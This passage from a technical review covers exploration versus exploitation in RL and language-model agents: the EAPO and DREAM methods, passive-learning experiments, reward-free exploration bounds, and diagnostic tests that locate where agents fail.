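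EAPO therefore credits information as well as final success. But the credit for information still depends on how well the agent uses it, because q is trained on the success of attempts in which the agent's current policy chooses the actions. If the agent can't use what it finds, q is unlikely to score the finding highly. DREAM's exploration reward also depends on learned models, but these don't depend on the exploitation policy using the exploration record.

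Hua and colleagues met this difficulty when they estimated the value of exploration directly from the current policy's attempts. Agents trained this way explored slightly less, and the researchers suggest that the method undervalued information the policy couldn't yet use. Results improved as they averaged more attempts per estimate, up to ten, and eventually matched those of the learned reward. Noise was probably a large part of the problem, because averaging reduces noise but can't correct for a policy that consistently fails to use what it finds.

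Two other parts of the method protect exploration during training. First, the agent learns from demonstrations to undo a step, for example by pressing "back", so that looking at the wrong screen doesn't ruin the whole attempt. Second, the algorithm compares actions only if they come from the same state after the same number of earlier visits. Otherwise, it would compare a first look with a final action that benefited from that look, and the first look would seem worse. In a test without this grouping, both exploration and success rose at first and then collapsed.

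The next table gives success rates (%) for Qwen models with 8 billion parameters. GRPO is a standard training method that rewards final success. The benchmarks are ALFWorld (household tasks in text), WebShop (online shopping), AndroidWorld (phone apps) and OSWorld (desktop computer tasks).

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.1 | 38.6 | 55.5 | 40.4 |
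| LaMer | 61.3 | 47.7 | 61.0 | 55.6 |
| EAPO | 76.0 | 65.6 | 82.1 | 64.3 |

EAPO did best on all four, but it differs from the other methods in several ways, including its written memory and its training in undoing steps. Hua and colleagues report that removing the exploratory reward significantly lowered success in every environment, which is better evidence that this reward matters.

Telling agents to explore was not enough. Hua and colleagues took models trained with four other methods, in three sizes each, and told them to try alternative actions in unfamiliar states on AndroidWorld. Success fell in eight of the twelve cases, including all three LaMer models. The scores don't show whether these agents looked in the wrong places or couldn't use what they found.

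EAPO's agents can also explore too much. With γ = 1, where delay is not penalized, they averaged 44.8 steps per AndroidWorld task, compared with 22.7 at γ = 0.9. Hua and colleagues report that the additional information could interfere with the agent's decisions.

### The case for training end to end

End-to-end training has the advantage of rewarding exactly what its designers want. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a large enough network can represent the best combination of exploration and exploitation. It can also learn to mix the two, to explore in ways that enable further exploration, and to stop when more information isn't worth gathering. Nobody has to choose a novelty bonus or supply problem IDs for this.

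A separate objective can also have flaws that no amount of training will fix. PEARL, one of the methods in Liu and colleagues' comparison, explores by guessing which problem it faces and acting as if the guess were right. Even with unlimited training, it would never learn to visit the map, because an agent that acts as if it already knows where the buses go has no reason to check. Other methods before DREAM rewarded agents for learning to predict everything about their surroundings, including details that didn't matter for the task.

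The evidence against end-to-end training comes mostly from small networks that start with no skills. They stall when exploration brings no benefit until the agent can use the results, especially if exploring also lowers its reward. But RL² did not stall in Norman and Clune's bandit once the guaranteed reward was removed. Language models, unlike those small networks, start with some ability to use information. The largest Gemma model chose well after researchers made it try every button, and fine-tuning the smallest on its own rationales made it try more buttons without a separate reward for exploring. In Hua and colleagues' comparison, LaMer beat GRPO on all four benchmarks at every model size, so end-to-end training over several attempts can work when the agent starts with some skill.

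A developer could also supply the information at first, train the agent to use it, and only then train exploration on the final reward. This would still reward the right thing while avoiding the worst of the circular dependence. In the eight-action bandit, an agent that already knew which action to take in each problem would earn 1 the first time it tried action 8, compared with an average of 0.125 after any other exploratory action.

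## Learning from data that another agent collected

When an agent learns from data that another agent collected, the information is a long record of situations, actions and rewards, and using it means learning a good policy from it. In deep reinforcement learning, where the agents are neural networks with several layers, a record that was enough for one agent to learn from is often not enough for another just like it. Schäfer and colleagues found that a policy learning from another policy's experience can do worse when the two behave too differently.

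### One network plays and two networks learn

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) takes its design from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein. They coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

In the computer version, two networks learn to play Atari video games. Each takes in the screen and gives every possible action a value, which is its estimate of the future reward after that action. The agent takes the action with the highest value, or a random one with a small probability ε. Training goes as follows:

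1. Both networks have the same architecture but start with different random weights.
2. The active network plays, and a buffer stores its latest million steps.
3. The training algorithm repeatedly draws a batch of steps from the buffer and updates both networks with it, using the same learning rule.
4. After every million steps, each network plays on its own for 500,000 steps to measure its score. The passive network's test games never enter the training data.

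A full run repeats this for 200 million steps of play. The passive network trains on exactly the same data as the active one, in the same order, but it generally scored far lower across 57 games. The same gap appeared with other learning algorithms and in simpler environments. Pong was an exception, probably because it has only three actions and many moves have no lasting effect.

After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states, on average across the games. They tended to agree on the value of the action the active network would take, but agreed less on the values of the others. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and these errors grew during training. The passive network's low scores are better evidence of failure than the 75 per cent figure, which overstates the problem somewhat because many moves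 in an Atari game make no difference and two networks that had each learned from their own play might also disagree often.

The passive network has a use shortfall, as defined for the ten-door game. The record contains what a successful agent did in each situation, so an ideal learner could at least have copied those actions.

### Three explanations for the gap

One possible cause is that the network learns partly from its own estimates. When an action brings reward r and leads to a new situation, the algorithm moves the action's value towards

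r + γ × (estimated value of the best action in the new situation),

where γ is slightly below 1. This is called bootstrapping, and it can spread an overestimate from one situation to others. To test its importance, Ostrovski and colleagues calculated the passive network's targets from the active network's estimates. Both networks then trained towards identical targets, and the passive one stopped overestimating relative to the active one. It still failed in all but the easiest games, so bootstrapping makes the problem worse but isn't its main cause.

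Another possibility is that the record contains too few examples of the actions the active network rejects. Raising ε, so that the active network took more random actions, brought the passive network's score closer to the active one's. Making the game itself unpredictable, by sometimes repeating the previous action in place of the chosen one, did not narrow the gap. Giving the passive network a larger buffer helped a little but mostly delayed the failure.

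In one test, researchers stopped training a network, let it keep playing, and trained an exact copy on the games it played. The copy started out as good as the original and learned from data that its own initial policy had produced, but its performance still fell quickly in all but the easiest games. The same happened when the copy only had to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action, which involves no bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for the recorded actions, but its values for rare actions drifted, and some became the highest.

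These values can drift because of function approximation. A table would store each value separately, but a network calculates all of them from shared weights, so training on one action changes the values of others. When the passive network borrowed its early layers from the active one and trained only the last layer itself, it played as well as the active network. The more layers it trained itself, the worse it played. Extra training on the same data also made it worse, so the problem was not simply too little training. The effect of network size is unclear because the main text reports that the gap was smaller in wider networks and larger in deeper ones, while an appendix reports the reverse.

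In a final variation, the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's values for every action, including those the active network had not taken. The gap between the two networks shrank greatly and closed in some games. The passive network had therefore mostly lacked information about the alternatives, which the record of play rarely contained.

### Why acting corrects errors that watching leaves in place

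Suppose three buttons always pay 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and a record contains 90 presses of the first button and none of the others. A network trained on this record learns that the first button pays 0.8, but nothing in the data controls its values for the other two. If each of those is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, both are below 0.8 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Otherwise the network presses one of the worse buttons, which pay 0.35 on average. Its expected payoff is

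0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.35 ≈ 0.64.

Another thousand presses of the first button would not help. But if the network could press the buttons itself and learn from the results, one press of an overrated button would show what it really pays. After at most two bad presses, the network would settle on the first button. An overestimate leads an agent to take the action, which produces the evidence against it. (An underestimate doesn't correct itself this way, so an agent also needs to explore.)

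The active network gets this correction only for its own errors. The passive network starts with different weights and makes different errors, and nothing leads the active network to try the actions that the passive one overrates. In a long game, errors also compound. A network that takes a bad action once in 100 steps on average has a 63 per cent chance of taking one within the first 100, and it may then be in a situation that the record doesn't cover. Even the exact copy had this problem, because it kept changing while the player that supplied its data stayed the same.

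If this explanation is right, a little of the learner's own experience should help a lot. Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive network play some games and added them to its training data. When 10 to 20 per cent of the training data came from its own games, the gap shrank substantially, and when half did, the gap disappeared.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and trains its policy on imagined runs. In a maze, only the agent that collected its own data reached the goal. Positions on its final route appeared a median of 650 times in the data it collected, compared with 54.5 for the route of an agent that trained on that finished record and 37 for the route of one that received the same batches in the same order. Across 31 tasks, Chen and colleagues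 let the agent with the finished record collect new experience whenever its predictions became too inaccurate on its own runs. This largely restored performance, and the new data averaged about 6 per cent of the record.

In a simplified Space Invaders, the agent with the finished record sometimes learned faster than the active one, because it had examples of high-scoring play from the start. But it learned poorly from good play alone. When the researchers gave it only the second half of the record, made after the active agent had improved, it did even worse than with the whole record.

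### Collecting data before the task is known

Data from another agent can be enough if it covers what a later learner might need. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) proved this for environments small enough to describe with a table. The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. An agent first explores without seeing rewards. A planner then receives the agent's data and a reward function r, which gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and has to find a good policy without further exploration.

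The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − p, the planner's policy π̂ satisfies

E[ V\*(s₁; r) − V^π̂(s₁; r) ] ≤ ε for every reward function r.

Here s₁ is the starting state, V\* is the highest expected total reward any policy could earn, and V^π̂ is what the planner's policy earns. (This ε is the permitted loss, not the probability of a random action.) In words, whatever task someone chooses afterwards, the same record is enough to come within ε of the best possible result. The number of episodes this takes grows in proportion to

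H⁵S²A / ε²,

leaving out logarithms and terms that matter less when ε is small.

To collect the data, the agent takes each state and step in turn and learns a set of policies for reaching that state at that step, as if arriving there were the only reward. On arrival it picks an action at random. It then fills the record by running policies drawn at random from all of these sets. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that an episode collected this way visits state s at a given step and takes action a there, and let P_π(s, a) be the same probability under some other policy π. For every state that some policy can reach with more than a negligible probability,

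P_π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH for every policy π and action a.

With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, the limit is 400. If some policy could reach a state and take a certain action there in 40 per cent of episodes, the record contains that combination in at least 0.1 per cent of episodes, or about 100 out of 100,000. The agent can ignore states that no policy reaches often, because they hardly affect any policy's total reward.

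This coverage protects the planner from the error that ruined the passive network. The planner counts how often each action leads to each state. With enough data, its estimate of every policy's value is within ε of the true value, so a bad policy can't look good merely because the record lacks data on it. The planner picks a policy whose estimated value is at most ε below that of the best policy. The errors in the two estimates can add another 2ε, so the chosen policy is at most 3ε worse than the best one. A more accurate record reduces this loss to the ε in the guarantee.

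Jin and colleagues show that any method guaranteed to cover every possible task needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes, compared with H²SA/ε² when the agent knows the reward in advance. The difference is a factor of S, the number of states, and Atari games have far too many states to list in a table. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two-phase approach to some larger problems with a linear structure, but deep networks have no comparable guarantee.

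### Broad data and ordinary algorithms

Experiments suggest that broad data can help deep networks too. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had agents explore in simulated robot bodies for a million steps without any task reward. They then labelled each step with the reward it would have earned on a chosen task, and trained a new learner on only the labelled data.

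They compared TD3, an algorithm for agents that collect data as they learn, with algorithms for learning from fixed records. One of these, TD3+BC, is TD3 with an added incentive to stay close to the recorded actions. On exploratory data, plain TD3 usually did best. On data from an agent that had been training for a particular task, TD3+BC did best at that task. This makes sense because staying close to the recorded actions keeps a learner from choosing an untested action that it overrates. That restriction helps when the recorded actions are good, but it limits the learner when they are aimless and the record already shows which ones to avoid.

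Exploratory data were especially useful for new tasks. Yarats and colleagues trained TD3 on four tasks with a two-legged walker, using either exploratory data or data from an agent that had learned to stand. Performance was 106 per cent higher on average with the exploratory data. The standing agent had not trained for three of the tasks (walking, running and flipping), so the comparison favours broad data. TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks with a mixed dataset that was 25 per cent exploratory as with a fully exploratory one.

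Broad data can also be of little use. With a robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which pushed the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. Chen and colleagues likewise found that purely exploratory data gave much worse results than task data on two difficult tasks, a four-legged robot learning to run from images and an arm learning to pick up and place an object. For the running robot, data from an agent that pursued both the task and novelty worked better than data from one that pursued only the task.

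In the three-button example, comparing a record of 90 presses of the best button with a record of 30 presses of each button shows why no single ranking of records can suit every learner.

| Learner | Payoff from 90 presses of the best button | Payoff from 30 presses of each button |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the most common action, choosing at random if there is a tie | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Takes the action with the highest learned value | 0.64 | 0.80 |
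| Ideal decision-maker | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The ideal decision-maker does equally well with either record, because a button it knows nothing about would give an average reward of 0.5 and it would stay with the one that gives 0.8. Neither record has a production shortfall. But the copier needs the narrow record and the value learner needs the broad one. The usefulness of data depends partly on the learner, so a developer who tests a data set with one algorithm learns little about how useful it would be to another.

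### Language models trained on their own or another model's attempts

Developers of language models similarly choose whether to train a model on its own attempts at a task or on another model's. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), another model's attempts can show the learner behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself, while training on its own attempts improves its behaviour in the situations it gets into.

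*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares training DeepSeek-Coder, with 6.7 billion parameters, on candidate programs it wrote itself and on candidates written by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both sets used the same problems and correctness tests. The table gives scores on two difficult coding benchmarks for KTO, a standard method that learns from examples marked good or bad, and for the paper's own method, which evaluates each function separately.

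| Benchmark and method | Own programs | Qwen's programs |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, KTO | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| LiveCodeBench, function by function | 0.131 | 0.127 |
| BigCodeBench Hard, KTO | 0.122 | 0.115 |
| BigCodeBench Hard, function by function | 0.128 | 0.122 |

The model's own programs worked better in all four cases, but the differences are small, and Qwen's programs worked slightly better on easier benchmarks. The two sets of programs may also differ in quality and variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote them. On LiveCodeBench, more detailed feedback removed most of the disadvantage of using Qwen's programs, which also suggests that the value of data depends on how the learner uses it.

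A model's own data can also go out of date, as it did for the exact copy in the Atari experiment. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on its own correct and reasonably short answers to make its reasoning more concise. The model's reasoning became much shorter and stayed accurate when it wrote new answers throughout training. When it wrote enough answers for 50 training steps at a time, its reasoning became only a little shorter and its accuracy fell substantially.

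The closest counterpart to the active and passive networks comes from Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and saved every answer it wrote. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the saved answers in the same order.

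When the copy repeated the original reinforcement-learning updates, it improved briefly and then collapsed. By step 100 it solved almost none of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Weighting each piece of an answer by how likely the copy was to write it delayed the collapse until about step 600. But when the researchers trained the copy to imitate all the saved answers, right and wrong alike, it stayed close to the first model throughout training, with an average gap of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks.

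Sheng and colleagues explain the difference by looking at what each update does. The reinforcement-learning update makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. A model that learns from its own answers seldom repeats a wrong answer once training has made it unlikely, so the pressure against that answer fades. A saved wrong answer keeps turning up as often as the first model wrote it, however unlikely the copy already finds it. Let π be the first model, π⁺ the distribution of its correct answers, and π̂ the copy. For each problem, the replayed updates push the copy to increase

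−KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂),

where KL(a ‖ b) measures how far b's probabilities are from a's and is zero when they match. The first term draws the copy towards the correct answers, but the second rewards it for moving away from the model that wrote them, and small differences can grow until the copy fails. Imitation does the opposite, because it reduces KL(π ‖ π̂).

The order of the data mattered too. When the copy imitated the saved answers in reverse order, its score on MATH-500 rose from about 57 to 70 per cent in the first 100 steps, then fell back to about 57 as it reached the first model's early answers. Repeatedly imitating only the last of the 1,000 batches brought the copy within one percentage point of the first model's final performance on three benchmarks. A smaller model, SmolLM2, needed the last 50 batches to come that close on a different set of problems.

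The researchers conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into discovering better answers rather than learning from them. The results support this for a copy that only has to match what the first model achieved. This is an easy case of learning from another agent's data because the two models start with identical weights. But a Qwen model about a third of the size also learned from the saved answers, and on two mathematics benchmarks it did about as well as when it trained on new answers from the finished larger model.

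## Tests that show which step failed

In the experiments with recorded data, one network produced the information and another used it, so a low score could be traced to one or the other. Most agents do both jobs, so a success rate can't show which job they did badly. Agents with opposite faults can succeed equally often, as they did in the ten-door game.

Language models can tie in the same way. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 in a grid of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. An agent could pick up three balls per episode, and the prompt told it to find out where the valuable ones were. In a 5 × 5 grid, o1-mini and Llama 3.3 (70B) collected about the same number of points, but o1-mini had discovered much more valuable balls to collect next time.

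A score can even fall while an agent is learning something useful. In the researchers' illustration, an agent that has been earning 9 of 15 possible points tries an unfamiliar route and earns only 3. But what it sees on the way would let an ideal decision-maker earn 12.

Researchers use five kinds of test to get past this problem.

| Test | What it isolates | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the information and measure the decision | Use | The agent might have gathered the information in a form that is easier or harder to read |
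| Give the agent's information to an ideal decision-maker | Production | A poor substitute for the ideal makes good information look useless |
| Alter the information and see whether the decision follows | Whether the decision depends on the information | The agent may have good reason to distrust the altered version |
| Score single actions | Moves that neither find anything new nor act on anything known | Forgetting can look like poor exploration |
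| Rerun the agent from successive steps | When its chance of success fell | A step includes a thought, an action and a result, and any of them may be the cause |

### Supplying the information

Harris and Slivkins tested producing information and using it separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025, revised 2026). To test how well a model uses information, they gave it a finished history and asked it to name the best option.

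In the simplest version, the history listed a reward of 0 or 1 for each of five buttons in every round. One button gave a 1 with probability ½ + Δ/2 and the other four with probability ½ − Δ/2, where Δ ranged from 0 to 0.5. The model had to name the button with the highest average so far. It couldn't gather more information, so a wrong answer meant it had failed to use what it had. GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often failed, especially when the history was long or the two best averages were close. This helps explain why the same two models did badly in earlier bandit experiments, where they also had to explore.

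In harder problems, the best button depended on numbers shown on a screen. Each button's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant and some noise, with different weights for each button. The noise was typically about twice as large as the effect of the numbers, so a model had to combine results from many rounds to work out the weights. Harris and Slivkins compared the models with linear regression, the standard method for estimating such weights.

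With five buttons, five numbers and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o did best when the researchers grouped similar rounds and showed it only the averages for the most relevant groups. It then chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Regression did much better than GPT-4o.

Regression has an advantage when rewards are weighted sums, so the researchers also described a room in words and set the rewards by rules with exceptions. For example, using a key earned a high reward if there was a chest on the table, but not if there was a bear in the room. Choices based on regression were correct only about 70 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did worse in every configuration.

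In a film-recommendation task, each recommendation earned up to 5 points, and regression averaged 4.06. GPT-5-nano averaged 2.73 when it saw 200 past rounds, but 3.86 when it saw only those for the ten most similar users. An ideal decision-maker could not do better by seeing fewer rounds, so part of GPT-5-nano's problem was handling a long history.

This kind of test measures how well a model uses information in the form supplied. These histories included the reward of every option in every round, which an agent would not see while playing. The printed prompts also required an answer with no explanation. However, letting GPT-4 reason in writing didn't help on a two-button problem with a shortened history. Its accuracy was 80 to 90 per cent without written reasoning and 60 to 85 per cent with it.

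### Supplying the decision-maker

Researchers can measure production alone by letting an ideal decision-maker act on what an agent has found. Grams and colleagues wrote a program that reads an agent's record and calculates the best route to the balls the agent has seen. As in the ten-door game, the return from that route splits the agent's loss into the production shortfall, which they call the exploration gap, and the rest, which they call the exploitation gap. The table gives both gaps for the last episode, as fractions of the highest possible return, averaged over grids of different sizes. One row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

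| Agent | Total loss | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest total loss of these agents, but its record was hardly more useful than one produced by random moves. o1-mini found almost everything that mattered. Its large exploitation gap doesn't show that it uses information badly, because the prompt told it to explore, which meant giving up points. The exploitation gap measures a shortfall in using information only if the agent was trying to earn as much as it could.

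This test requires a problem whose ideal decision can be calculated. When Grams and colleagues replaced their program with Llama 3.3, the results were unreliable. An ideal or near-ideal program can also measure how well an agent uses information if the program gets the same information as the agent, as the reference policy did in the stock-ordering experiments.

Harris and Slivkins tested production with a standard decision-maker rather than an ideal one. A model proposed a few candidates from a very large set of options, and a version of the UCB rule then chose among them for 1,000 rounds. The same rule made all the choices, so a higher reward meant the model had proposed better candidates.

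One set of options was 1,682 films, with rewards based on a single viewer's ratings. The model had to propose a varied list without knowing the viewer's taste. With 19 films, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral-7B scored 678 and 675, apparently out of 1,000. Choosing one film at random from each of 19 genres scored 617, and choosing 19 films entirely at random scored 600. With ten films, Mistral-7B scored 735, compared with 570 for random choices.

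In another test, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and proposed titles for it. The reward measured how close each proposal was in meaning to the real title, with 1 for a perfect match. In six areas of physics and mathematics, five proposals averaged between 0.68 and 0.83. A program that picked five relevant but varied titles from other papers scored between 0.39 and 0.52.

It isn't clear how much exploration this took. A single proposal, which leaves the UCB rule nothing to choose between, already earned 0.63 to 0.81. Going from one proposal to five added at most 0.10, partly because the rule also has to use rounds trying the worse proposals. GPT-4o's advantage seems to have come mainly from writing a suitable title in the first place.

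### Whether the two abilities come apart in the same models

Harris and Slivkins tested GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5, Mistral-7B and Gemma 3 on both producing information and using it. These models proposed better candidates than the baselines but made worse choices than linear regression. The study tested the GPT-5 models only on using information, so GPT-5-mini's perfect score there can't be compared with a score for producing it.

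The results show that a model can do well on one test and badly on the other, but not that these models are better at producing information than at using it, because the baselines were so different. Linear regression is a strong method for the problems it was used on, while a random list of films is easy to beat. The tasks also required different skills. Proposing films or titles takes general knowledge and a feel for language, while choosing a button takes statistics. Finally, the models proposed their candidates before seeing any rewards, so they never had to use earlier results to decide what to try next.

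Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested models on tasks where general knowledge could not help. They simulated laboratory campaigns with noisy measurements, in which an agent divides a fixed budget between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Some of the data came from real proteins, scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. Three of the five models used most of their budget on retesting. When the researchers gave them a list of untried candidates, they retested less, and two of them made much better final choices on the protein data. These models had apparently run out of new candidates that seemed worth trying, whereas Harris and Slivkins's models were good at coming up with candidates.

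Which of the two abilities is stronger therefore depends on the task as well as the model. In the earlier bandit experiments, by contrast, the largest Gemma 2 model chose better than it explored.

### Altering the information

A model can also give the right answer without using the information supplied. This can be tested by altering the information and checking whether the answer changes, as in the experiments that reversed biological evidence. Measuring the causal influence of communication applies the same idea to messages between agents. A related test is to plant a solution, which adds information instead of changing it.

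Such tests show whether a decision depends on the information, but not whether the decision is good. They are most informative when the agent has no prior opinion about the facts and researchers also check that responding to those facts raises the reward.

### Scoring single actions

The tests described so far require control over what an agent knows or who decides. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's moves without looking at its reasoning. The agent walks over a grid and learns what a cell contains only by stepping on it. Some cells contain tasks with random names such as "D7UX", and the agent may have to complete some tasks before others. It wins by completing the goal task. This is like finding pasta, sauce and cheese in an unfamiliar kitchen and combining them in the right order.

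What counts as a sensible destination depends on what the agent has found:

- If it knows of no task that is ready to complete, its targets are the unvisited cells it knows it can reach.
- If the goal is ready, the goal is the only target.
- If other tasks are ready and there are no unvisited cells left, its targets are those tasks.
- If other tasks are ready and there are still unvisited cells, both kinds of cell are targets.

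A move is an error if it neither reaches a target nor takes the agent closer to at least one. This rule isn't enough by itself, because an agent between two targets could walk back and forth for ever while always getting closer to one of them. When there is more than one target, the researchers therefore also track a "stale score",

S = c + e + n,

from the last time the agent completed a task or entered a new cell. Here c is the number of separate loops the agent has made, e counts each crossing between the same two cells after the second, and n counts each visit to the same cell after the second. A move that raises S is an error. For example, an agent in the middle of an explored corridor may go up, come back and go down without penalty. Coming back again is an error because it is the agent's third visit to the middle.

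An error counts against exploration if the agent had to explore, against exploitation if it had to go to a known task, and against both if it could do either. Dividing each count by the number of moves of the relevant kind gives an error rate.

Across 13 models, the exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in success, and the exploitation error rate for less than 1 per cent. This doesn't show that exploration is the main weakness of language models in general, because on these maps an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. An agent that gets lost also keeps making errors until it runs out of moves, so failure itself can raise the error rate.

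GPT-4.1 made many more exploration errors than exploitation errors, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's two error rates were closer together. When the tasks had meaningful names from pasta recipes, GPT-4.1's success rose from 15 to 45 per cent and it made fewer exploration errors. Flash Lite's success stayed at 25 per cent. Its exploitation error rate fell from 9 to 1.5 per cent, but its exploration error rate rose from 18 to 24 per cent, perhaps because the names led it to pursue known tasks instead of looking for new ones.

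Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map, but they behaved differently. In the second half of a run, Opus tended to go straight to a known task, even when an equally short path would have taken it through new cells. Gemini kept exploring on the way.

Models with stronger reasoning did better, but they also differ in other respects, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The test of scaffolding is better controlled. In it, Park and colleagues added a program that summarised which cells the agent had visited, which unvisited cells it could reach, and which tasks were ready. The table gives the results in per cent.

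| Model | Summary | Success | Exploration errors | Exploitation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9 | 17.2 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0 | 29.7 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

The summary contained only what the agent could have worked out from its earlier observations, yet it removed more than four-fifths of the exploration errors. These agents produced too little new information largely because they had lost track of where they had been. An action score can identify a wasted move, but the cause may be a failure to use information the agent already had.

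### Finding where the chance of success fell

Software repair has no short list of sensible moves, so researchers need another way to locate a failure. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how an agent's prospects changed during a failed run. They restored the files to their state after a given step, gave the agent its own record up to that point, and let it continue. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of

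V(hₜ) = P(success | record up to step t, and the steps that remain).

The decisive step is the one at which V falls most. In one run, the agent had to fix the spacing of figures in a plotting library. After step 5, where it read the code for the SubFigure class, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6, it decided the fault was in the GridSpec class and searched for that instead. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded.

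Shen and colleagues analysed 47 failed runs by their main agent, which used a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. All the runs were on SWE-Bench Verified tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. Each run took an average of 331 continuations. In 35 of the 47, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit. The first edit came 46 per cent of the way through a run on average, so steps picked at random would fall at or before it in about 22 runs. A smaller Qwen model's decisive steps also tended to come early.

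Of the 47 decisive steps, 38 (81 per cent) were reads and 6 per cent were edits. But 75 per cent of all steps were reads, so we would expect about 35 of the decisive steps to be reads by chance. The evidence that failures begin early is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they begin with reading.

The exact step is also uncertain. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually, with no single step responsible for half the loss. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the right step 28 per cent of the time and came within three steps 47 per cent of the time. Continuations that start later in a run also have fewer steps left, which lowers V even if the agent does nothing wrong. The researchers repeated the test on ten runs, giving every continuation the full allowance of steps, and the decisive step stayed within three steps of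 its original position in six of them.

Reading the record of a run takes far fewer resources than rerunning it, but the two methods gave very different results. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to name the first mistake in each run, and the models named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. V did not fall at about two-thirds of the steps they named. A human annotator did little better, as V did not fall at five of the ten steps that the researchers could check. These results are a reason for caution about studies such as *Aegis*, which classified failures by tracing each run to the first step that went wrong.

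### Bad information or a bad conclusion?

An agent's chance of success can drop sharply at a read for two reasons. The agent may have looked in the wrong place and missed the evidence it needed, which is a failure of production, or it may have seen the right evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion, which is a failure of use. Each step contains the agent's thought, its command and the output, and every continuation starts with all three in the record, so a fall in V can't show which of the three caused it.

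In the plotting example, the code the agent read at step 5 may have been enough to identify the fault, or the agent may have stopped reading too soon. Shen and colleagues attribute the collapse to the agent's commitment to a wrong hypothesis. They suggest more generally that the interpretation an agent adopts may matter more than the information it acquires, but they leave this for further research.

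Their interpretation is plausible because the search at step 6 deleted nothing. The agent still had 94 steps left, and an ideal decision-maker could have gone back to SubFigure. V measures this agent's prospects, so the collapse in V means the agent was very unlikely to go back. If it never did, its final record may not have contained enough for a repair. A test that gave this record to an ideal decision-maker would then count the loss as a production shortfall. A wrong conclusion early in a run can therefore appear as missing information at the end.

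Another run shows how closely producing information and using it can be linked. The agent, trying to explain why a web library failed to connect through a proxy, decided that a security fix in Python was to blame. At the next step it wrote a script to test that idea, and successes fell from 6 of 16 continuations to 2 of 24. Writing a test is normally a good way to produce information, but this one tested a wrong explanation.

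Two changes to the method could help separate the explanations. Researchers could keep the command and its output but remove the agent's thought. If V recovered, the conclusion was probably at fault. They could also keep the thought and add the relevant code to the output. If V recovered then, the agent could use the evidence but had not looked in the right place. Shen and colleagues' continuations left the record unchanged, so they don't show which explanation is right.
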